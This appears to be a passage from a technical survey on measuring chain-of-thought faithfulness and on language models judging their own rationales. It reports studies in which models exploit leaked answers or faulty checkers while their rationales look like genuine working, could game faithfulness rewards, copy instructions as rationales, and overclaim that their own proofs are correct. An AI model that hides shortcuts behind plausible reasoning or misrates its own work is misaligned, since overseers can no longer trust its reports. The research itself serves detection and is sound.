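Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 rationales for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. They then cut each rationale off after every sentence, made the model answer from each shortened version, and counted how often that answer matched the original one. The rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems of AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three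 sets of grade-school science questions.

Rationales that changed answers did not necessarily improve them. Answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, showed the second-strongest dependence on the rationale, yet writing one raised accuracy by only one point. The rationales must have changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

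Yu and colleagues turn the curve into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let the rationale have T tokens, and let pₖ be the probability of the model's answer given the question and the first k tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving this answer or giving another. Writing h(p) for the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p):

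JS(p, q) = h((p + q)/2) − [h(p) + h(q)]/2

With these base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 for equal probabilities and 1 for probabilities of 0 and 1. Treating each line of rationale A as one cutting point gives:

| Cut after | First model: p | JS | Second model: p | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.004 |
| Line 2 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Line 3 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| CIR (average) | | 0.28 | | 0.002 |

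Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether an outside reader can recover the answer from the rationale without the question. A program deletes the answer from the rationale, leaving t′. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows t′ to an answer twice, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Rationale A still contains "24 + 24" after the deletion, so the reader should reach 48 both times and SR is 1. The rationale "Find what each group pays and add the amounts" gets 0, because nobody can carry it out without the question. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a rationale can pass without every necessary step.

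### What outcome rewards do to both scores

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles such as rotating a matrix or counting bits. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In a parallel experiment with a Llama model of similar size, the rationales for one number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", which the model had copied from its instructions.

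The likely reason is that many of these tasks don't require written reasoning. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, answering immediately was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the model that wrote rationales was 18 points more accurate. Low CIR and SR therefore often meant that the rationale wasn't helping.

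Across the 40 puzzles, both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This is not a general threshold. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, yet CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The gains in CoT-Pass@K described earlier also came from hard mathematics, and they concern whether the reasoning is valid, so they are compatible with puzzle answers depending less on the rationale.

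Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was a little supervised training before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they trained the model on rationales by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. Without this supervised training, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, and even two to eight examples raised both. Final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

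The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. But a model can earn a higher CIR without relying more on its rationale, by answering badly whenever its rationale is cut short. SR rose too, which is evidence that the models did more than this, because SR comes from another model reading the rationale. A model can also inflate SR by copying the question into the rationale. Yu and colleagues checked for this by also deleting paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

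### Detecting shortcuts by how early the answer appears

An early plateau is more worrying when the model may have taken its answer from a leak or a faulty checker. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measures "reasoning effort" with a method called TRACE. At each cut, TRACE samples several forced answers and averages the reward they would earn. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the rationale used. A large area means the model needed little of the rationale to earn the reward.

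The score was tested on models trained with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics experiment, the known answer appeared before each question, disguised as a problem number. For example, a question about triangles in a cube began with "24." The model's rationale looked like ordinary working with a correction near the end, but when the model was forced to answer much earlier in the rationale, its answers already earned the reward.

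TRACE flags a response if it scores above the model's average before training. With leaked answers, its F1 came close to 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter judge that read the rationales levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a smaller judge scored below 0.1. The researchers labelled a response as a shortcut if it failed when they replaced the hint with a wrong one, so the labels do not depend on how the rationale reads.

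TRACE has to know the reward, including the faulty one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, remove that requirement by measuring how firmly the model has committed to any answer. After each step, they force an answer and look at the model's probabilities for the first token of it:

C = Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over every token i in the vocabulary

This is the entropy with its sign reversed. It is 0 if the model is certain of one token and becomes more negative as the probabilities spread out. A response is suspicious if C is high from early on, which the paper calls premature commitment. For Qwen2.5-3B, the F1 scores were:

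| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reading the rationale | TRACE | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is…" | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, answer disguised as a problem number | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, checker also accepts multiples of 5 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, solution placed in the prompt | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
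| Code, checker also accepts anything containing "2" | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The two curve-based methods are about equally good in mathematics, but the commitment score takes about a fifteenth of the time because it needs no repeated sampling. Neither works well on the professor's hint. If half of the test responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than any of the three methods scored on code with that hint. Zhang and colleagues also chose the thresholds for both curve-based methods using labelled examples, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have.

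Their experiments also show why the curve should follow the model's own answer. Tracking the probability of the known answer worked very well for disguised answers in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a random shortcut scores higher than a random honest response, so 0.5 is guessing. With the checker that accepted multiples of 5, the AUROC fell to 0.10, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed, because the model was working toward a multiple of 5 instead of the known answer. Asking the model whether its answer would pass did worse than guessing in all three mathematics settings.

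Wang and colleagues note that their method suits tasks that require extended reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a model may guess from the options and write the rationale afterwards, even when the answer hasn't leaked. They also expect that penalising high TRACE scores in training would teach models to reveal the shortcut only at the end. Nobody has tested this, but the CIR reward creates a similar incentive because it is also higher when the answer appears late.

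### Inserting a flawed argument

Another test changes the rationale's content and checks whether the model follows it. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) built a benchmark of 7,186 questions, each with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They insert the argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue.

In the ticket problem, the inserted text might be "All six people pay $12, so the total is 72." To pass, a model has to meet three conditions:

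- Its original output is consistent, meaning that the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model openly identifies the reason for a change.
- Its output after the insertion is consistent in the same sense.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

A model that normally answers 48 passes if it accepts the false premise and answers 72. It fails the second condition if it ignores the inserted text and writes 48 without comment.

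Twelve open-weight models failed on 49.7% of the cases. The average pass rate was 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. Reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate in both model families where Han and colleagues could isolate its effect, from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the pass rate once they controlled for model and task.

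Under the third condition, a model that writes "Children pay half, so 72 is wrong; the total is 48" fails because its conclusion is the same as before, even though it found the flaw in the argument and explained the correction. The benchmark therefore penalises models for openly rejecting bad arguments as well as for ignoring them. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, so this rule doesn't explain the overall result, but it makes a strong model's low score ambiguous.

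### A dependent answer can still be wrong

None of these tests checks whether the reasoning is correct. Rationale B, "4 children at $12 is 48", is invalid, but it may be the only reason that a model answers 48, in which case its CIR would be high. Its SR would be 1, because a reader can multiply 4 by 12 without seeing the question. In *RFEval*, a model can even pass by following a false argument to a wrong answer.

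A model's answer can also depend little on a valid rationale if the answer was easy and the model settled on it before writing the rationale. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with a judge's guesses, based on the same partial rationales, about which option the model had chosen. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers predicted its final choice well from the start, long before the judge could. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the forced answers and the judge's guesses both began near chance and improved together.

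For one MMLU question, about the term "New World Order", the model's internal activations indicated over 90% confidence in one option before it wrote anything. It then wrote out reasoning that went through all four options three times. This reasoning does not explain how the model reached its choice, but it could still be a sound argument for it. Truncation scores therefore do poorly at identifying valid rationales.

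*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined 1,303 rationales that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful and found that the unfaithful labels were concentrated on wrong answers. A score evaluated against such labels can therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness when it mostly predicts which answers are wrong.

### Do forced answers distort the measurement?

A forced answer shows what the model would output if interrupted, which may differ from what it had already computed. A model interrupted after the second line of rationale A could add 24 and 24 internally at that point. An early plateau could therefore mean that the model had already computed 48, or only that it could do so when forced to answer. In the second case, without the interruption, it might still have taken the answer from the rationale's last line.

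Altering the text helps to separate these cases. Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there. This changed answers more than truncation did on all eight datasets. On MMLU, their measure of dependence was 0.21 with mistakes and 0.12 with truncation. So a model that can reach the same answer without its rationale may still follow the rationale when it has one. Part of the difference could be noise, because sampling a new continuation sometimes changes the answer even without a mistake.

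The prompt can also supply the early answer. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 GSM8K problems to Qwen2.5-3B, with the known answer in a private note to the tutor. When forced to answer after the first 10% of its rationale, the model was right 99.7% of the time. When the researchers removed the note and forced answers from the same partial rationales, it was right only 12.6% of the time, compared with 11.3% for partial rationales it had written without seeing the note. The early answers had come almost entirely from the note, not the rationale.

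A high score from a shortcut detector shows that a shortcut was available, but the model may not have needed it. The model solved 746 of the problems both with and without the note, and on nearly all of them it still answered much earlier when the note was visible. To find out whether the note influenced the final answers, Shen and colleagues replaced it with a number that was one too high. Accuracy fell from 78.2% without a note to 61.3%, and 70% of the wrong answers were the number in the note.

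Interruptions can also bias the result in the other direction. Boppana and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activations. In the smaller DeepSeek models, the probes improved as the rationale went on, while forced answers hardly did. They suggest that the interrupting prompt may be unlike anything the model would write itself. If so, forced answers miss some of the information already in the model's activations, and CIR is too high.

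*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which cutting a structured rationale after its second step lowered the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%, well below its 44.7% average when answering directly without documents. The paper attributes this to an output format that the model had started but could no longer complete. Much of the answer's apparent dependence on the rationale therefore probably came from interrupting the format.

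*LIFT* (2025), which defines a truncation score as a drop in log-probability, points out that truncation at least avoids the unnatural text that insertions introduce. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared inserted sentences with ones the model generated itself, using scenarios where a model may decide to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the decision. When they resampled the model until it produced a sentence with a similar meaning, the effect was much larger, and for some types of sentence blackmail stopped altogether. A model that ignores an inserted argument, as in *RFEval*, might therefore have followed a similar argument that it generated itself.

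Different tests can also give different results for the same model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replaced whole rationales with three dots and, separately, trained models to unlearn single steps. Gemma-3-4B's answers were relatively sensitive to the replacement but not to the unlearning, while Llama-3.2-3B often changed its answer after unlearning.

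A few controls make a truncation curve easier to interpret. Forcing an answer before the first word of the rationale shows what the model can do from the prompt alone, and forcing one after the last word should reproduce the original answer. If it often doesn't, the interruption is changing the result. If the prompt may contain a leak, repeating the test without the leak shows which early answers came from the rationale. For complex loopholes, which a model is more likely to mention in its rationale, Wang and colleagues suggest interrupting less abruptly, by making the model wrap up its reasoning before it answers.

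## Having a model judge its own rationales

A judge model assesses what each step of a rationale states, which a test of dependence does not do. Unless the prompt includes a known answer, worked solution or rubric, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. In self-evaluation, the model used that same knowledge to write the rationale.

### Four formats

A judge can assess the rationales for the ticket problem in four formats:

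- Probability. The program asks whether the rationale is correct and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If these are 0.30 and 0.60, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. This takes one pass through the model and one token of output, but it needs access to token probabilities.
- Grade. The judge gives a number, say from 1 to 5. Whole numbers produce ties, so some programs weight each grade by its probability. A judge that gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 then returns 4.2.
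- Pairwise choice. The judge reads two rationales and picks the better one. Finding the best of eight takes 7 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 28 if every rationale meets every other. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel a preference for whichever comes first, doubles the cost.
- First wrong step. The judge names the earliest error or reports none. For C, the right verdict is the third step. This takes more output if the judge works through every step, but a person can check the verdict quickly.

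The prompt has to define "correct", because the judge should accept rationale B if the word refers to the answer and reject it if the word refers to the reasoning. Pairwise comparison has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't measure how good either rationale is. A judge comparing B with D has to pick a winner even though both are invalid.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict can make it more accurate. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked models to identify the first wrong step in mathematical solutions that human annotators had found fully correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate fell from 18.5% to 6.3%, but the judges used about 18 times as many output tokens.

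### Why judging can be easier than solving

A model judging a solution only has to check the steps, without searching for them as it would when solving the problem. In the problem about six consecutive primes with a known product, the primes can be checked by multiplying them together, which is easier than finding them. A judge can also look for a fault many times, and one real fault is enough to reject a rationale.

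This advantage is greatest for random errors. A model that wrote 24 + 24 = 46 by chance will probably get 48 when it repeats the sum. The advantage disappears when the error comes from a gap or mistake in what the model has learned. A model that has wrongly learned that Einstein died in 1965 can use that date in a rationale and then approve the rationale as a judge, however many times it checks.

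In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of such gaps by having 11 models judge three other models' answers to questions that the judges also answered themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 as a judge of 88.8% on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on those it had got wrong. All 11 judges had a higher F1 on the questions they had answered correctly.

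Much of that gap may not come from missing knowledge. The F1 measures how well a judge identifies right answers, so it depends on the share of answers that are right. A judge that accepted everything would score 95% where 90% of the answers are right, and 33% where 20% are. Questions the judge can't answer tend to be hard for the other models too, which lowers the share of right answers. Lin and colleagues also conclude that this share matters more than whether the judge can answer the question. The judges did lean towards approval, and the share of answers they accepted exceeded the share that were right by 11 to 22 percentage points.

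One proposed remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. This raised the correlation between answering well and judging well by 0.35 on average. In self-evaluation, though, this compares two of the model's own answers, so, like voting, it can miss an error that both contain.

### Learning to judge from answer labels

Kawabata and Sugawara studied what a judge learns when its training examples include false positives. They used Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to write solutions and, after further training, to judge them. GPT-4 labelled the rationales as valid or invalid using supporting facts from the dataset. The 19% process accuracy on StrategyQA mentioned earlier comes from these labels, which agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on 100 rationales (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers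 examined 100 StrategyQA rationales that GPT-4 had rejected, they found errors in all but three.

The trained judge, or verifier, gives the probability that a solution is correct. Kawabata and Sugawara trained three versions with different positive examples:

- wrong solutions whose final answer they had replaced with the right one
- solutions with right answers, whatever the rationale, which is the usual practice
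- solutions with right answers and rationales that GPT-4 had accepted

For each test question, the verifier had to choose among five solutions. One was valid, two had right answers with invalid rationales, and two had wrong answers. A random choice would find the valid solution 20% of the time.

On StrategyQA, the usual verifier picked the one valid rationale out of five candidates 30% of the time. Random choice would have picked it 20% of the time, so the verifier had learned a weak preference for valid rationales, although Kawabata and Sugawara describe such verifiers as tending to select faulty reasoning. The version trained on swapped answers stayed near chance, while the version trained on GPT-4's selections did significantly better than the usual one. As Kawabata and Sugawara replaced more of the usual examples with GPT-4's selections, the verifier chose valid rationales more often,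 but its rate of choosing right answers hardly changed.

### Pairwise selection with REPS

GPT-4 could help here only because it was much stronger than the model it was checking. Kawabata and Sugawara's method, REPS, has the model select its own training examples:

1. Llama-2 7B writes many solutions to a question, and a program keeps eight with the right answer.
2. The program pairs them off. The same model compares the rationales in each pair five times, in alternating order, and the majority decides.
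3. The winners meet in further rounds until one is left, after 7 matches and 35 comparisons.
4. The last solution becomes a positive example for training the verifier.

For comparison, they also had the model grade each of the eight rationales five times from 1 to 5, which takes 40 assessments. The verifiers then found the valid solution at these rates:

| Dataset | Answer labels only | Selected by grade | Selected by REPS |
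|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.9% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| DROP (questions about paragraphs) | 36.0% | 40.7% | 40.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 30.4% | 39.0% |

Pairwise choices clearly beat grades on two of the three datasets with about the same number of judgments. The benefit was almost entirely in the rationales rather than the answers. When the verifiers chose among five ordinary samples, REPS raised the accuracy of the chosen answer by 2.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.2 on StrategyQA.

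Even a perfect judge would sometimes pick a solution with an invalid rationale, because some questions have no valid candidate. If each right-answer solution independently has a 19% chance of a valid rationale, all eight candidates are invalid for about 19% of questions (0.81⁸). The true share is probably higher, because valid rationales cluster on the easier questions.

More judging made the results worse. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the number of candidates from 4 to 64 and the number of comparisons per match from 3 to 20, the verifier found fewer valid solutions and the selected rationales grew longer. The judge evidently favored longer rationales, and each further round amplified that bias, just as voting amplifies a common wrong answer. They suggest tuning both numbers on a validation set, but that requires some rationales with trustworthy validity labels.

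The 19% figure is a poor guide to newer models. A model that reasons validly on 90% of yes/no questions and guesses on the rest would have a process accuracy of 95%. Newer judges are also better at finding errors, especially when they reason first, but features of a rationale unrelated to its validity still affect their judgments.

### How visible reasoning sways a judge

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The judge had to decide whether the answer was right, and could not reason before deciding. Qwen3-8B had answered 500 factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, and 23.2% of its answers were right. The paper gives errors as shares of all answers. Converted to shares of the wrong and right answers, they are:

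| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

After reading the reasoning, the weaker judges accepted more answers and the stronger ones accepted fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected most of the wrong answers but also nearly half of the right ones. Some of those rejections may have been sensible, because a rationale can contain a false step even if its answer is right. The study counts them all as errors because it scores judges only on whether they identify correct answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning instead, all the judges accepted more answers after reading it.

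A judge that accepts almost every answer can score well on a dataset where most answers are correct. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of GSM8K questions correctly. When the same model judged those answers, its verdicts were correct 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers when it saw the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also had Qwen3 models judge their own answers immediately after writing them. Qwen3-8B accepted 49% of its wrong answers. A separate copy that read the same reasoning also accepted 49%, and a copy that saw only the answers accepted 42%. Tu and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning misleads the judge, whether or not the judge has just written it. Qwen3-14B's results fit this conclusion, but Qwen3-32B's do not, because it accepted 68% of its own wrong answers while a copy that saw only the answers accepted 77%. The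 rates also depend heavily on the set-up. With reasoning visible, Qwen3-8B accepted 86% of its wrong answers in the main experiment and 49% in this one.

Another test added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of the reasoning. The share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted fell from 91% to 61%. The share that DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted fell from 24% to 1%, although 45% of the answers were right and none had changed. Placing the same statements at the end lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate by only five points. Training a model on such a judge's verdicts would strongly reward smooth writing, especially in the opening lines.

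### Self-preference or ordinary error?

A model that approves its own faulty rationale may be biased towards its own output, or it may be unable to detect the fault. The cause matters because replacing the judge with a different model of equal ability would correct only the bias.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own responses over others of equal quality. Twenty models responded to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the responses out of 10, and two responses counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged equal pairs that included its own response, seeing each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of these pairs in which the model chose its own response both times, minus the rate at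 which it chose a designated response in pairs written by other models.

Eight models favoured their own responses and nine disfavoured them. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against 42%. Three models showed no significant bias, but this does not always mean that a model judged fairly. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, was evidently choosing by position, since it chose its own response in both orders only 0.7% of the time, the same as its baseline.

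The test depends on the responses being equal in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin within which responses counted as equal, so some of the apparent bias could be real differences in quality. Most of the requests were for text or information, and few were reasoning problems.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that studies of self-preference have mostly measured ordinary error on hard questions. Many such studies look at questions that the judge itself answered wrongly and count how often it prefers its own answer to a better one. But these are also the questions on which it is least able to recognise a better answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's response with an inferior response to the same question by another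 model, and measured the difference:

excess = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

On MATH-500, when the alternative was right, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33% and other models' wrong answers about 38%, so it showed no favouritism towards its own. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54% and other models' about 34%, but the 54% is an average over only 20 answers.

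Across 37,448 comparisons, ordinary error accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The share was about 99% on MATH-500 but 68% on a test of truthfulness. The self-preference that remained was no longer statistically significant in about half of the experiments. The judges were mostly older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and more of the bias tended to remain in the larger ones.

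The biases that Yang and colleagues found in newer models can coexist with this result, because preferences can affect judgments more on open-ended requests than on problems with one right answer. For mathematical rationales, the evidence suggests that the judge's inability to solve or check the problem matters more than bias. This inability is no less harmful, since Llama 3.1 8B has a 33% chance of endorsing a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. A different judge will help only if it can solve or check problems that the original judge could not.

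### Labels that say whose work it is

A judge that doesn't favor its own work may still respond to being told that the work is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated authorship from writing style by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then graded the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the judges showed no overall self-preference after the researchers excluded two judges whose grades hardly varied and corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

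They then paired selections that a judge had graded similarly and labelled each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Every selection appeared under both labels, so half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average grade by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The selection's actual source had no detectable effect on the grade.

Six of the ten judges raised their grades for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work attributed to others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised grades for work labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered grades for work attributed to others. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall grades by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility grades by 0.12.

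Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with right answers, where a judge has a firmer basis for its grade. Still, authorship labels are easy to remove, including the "your" in a prompt such as "check your solution above".

### Leniency after earlier checks and repairs

Many systems have one model check a solution, repair it and then check the next. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether the earlier work changes the later verdict. Before asking for the first wrong step, they placed a completed check and repair of a different problem in the judge's context. In a control condition, they used an exchange of the same length about something else. Relative to the control, false alarms on correct solutions changed as follows:

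| Judge | False alarms with no earlier exchange | Effect of an earlier check and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −4.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −8.8 points |

The effect went in the same direction for all three models under all five wordings of the request. An earlier episode in which Ministral had found an error made it even more lenient, so it was not simply repeating its last verdict.

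A judge may raise fewer false alarms because it is better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, or because it reports fewer errors overall. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore ran the same test on solutions with known errors. The detection rate also fell, by 0.3 to 1.6 points compared with no earlier exchange. The judges had raised their threshold for reporting an error but were not measurably better at telling good solutions from bad.

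The leniency helped anyway, because these judges had been far too strict. In a hand check of 50 of Ministral's original false alarms, 41 were simply wrong. In one case, Ministral accepted that 5 trees × 6 lemons × 10 years is 300 but rejected the handling of the units. Overall accuracy rose because the judges raised far fewer false alarms and missed only a few more errors. When the two Qwen models could reason first, they already raised few false alarms, and the same shift brought no measurable benefit. A judge that already misses too many errors would presumably get worse.

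The researchers chose these three models because their false-alarm rates responded to instructions to be strict or lenient. The rate for one of two models they set aside moved slightly in the opposite direction, so the effect doesn't hold for every model. A developer can keep verdicts comparable by asking for each one in a fresh context.

### Rewarding the judge for real faults

Like a solver's answer, a judge's grade can be right even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a model to write and check mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Proofs often have no final answer to match, so the training reward had to come from a judge.

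The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and grades it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians graded a set of proofs to provide targets. At first, the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade, if its output followed the required format.

This reward does not depend on the list of faults. If the experts give rationale B a 0, a verifier that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward, even if its reason is the wrong claim that 4 × 12 is not 48. The real faults are the children's fare and the missing adults.

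Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with "meta-verification". Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and another model learned from those ratings to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. The verifier's reward became a product:

R = R_format × R_grade × R_meta

The verifier now earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates its analysis 0 for inventing a fault, even when its grade is right. On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so part of the rise could come from the verifier adapting to what that meta-verifier rates highly.

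### Rewarding the writer for admitting faults

When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well as the proof:

R = 0.76 × (proof's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-analysis)

The verifier supplies the proof's grade. If the self-analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

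| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof is flawed than for denying it, but a correct proof earns far more. Its best strategy is to find and fix its errors before it finishes.

As the writer improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues generate them in a loop:

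1. The writer trains on the verifier's grades and produces new proofs.
2. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
3. Several meta-verifications vote on each analysis that reports a fault.
4. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive the vote, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or drop out.
5. The verifier trains on the new grades, and the cycle starts again.

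This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds, and in quality checks, its grades agreed well with expert judgment. It works because repeated analyses are much more likely to catch a flaw than a single one. If a single analysis finds a flaw 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time.

But if the verifier misses the flaw, it grades the proof 1, and the next verifier learns that such proofs are correct. This is a real risk because the writer starts each round as a copy of the verifier and may miss the same flaws. People who use this loop should therefore keep sending some of the proofs graded 1 to human experts.

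The competition results suggest that shared blind spots did not seriously impair the system. Human experts confirmed full solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, they gave the model 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. The proof of every fully solved problem passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and the model usually identified the real faults in the other proofs.

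Those results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It could revise for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not test the model on the competitions without meta-verification, so its contribution to the scores is unknown.

### Training only on judging

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether learning to judge also improves solving. They trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems. A second copy of each earned rewards only for saying correctly whether its own solutions were right. Solving accuracy is the average over six benchmarks, and judging accuracy refers to solutions by another model:

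| Model | Trained to | Solving accuracy | Tokens per solution | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The copies trained to judge solved about as many problems as the others, with much shorter solutions. This is probably because a judge without a reference often has to solve the problem itself, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards solving. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average for the 1.5B and 7B models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

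Chen and colleagues also report that the benefit is one-way, since learning to solve does not improve judging. That holds for the two smaller models but not for the 7B model. Training to solve raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points from 64.5%, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge.

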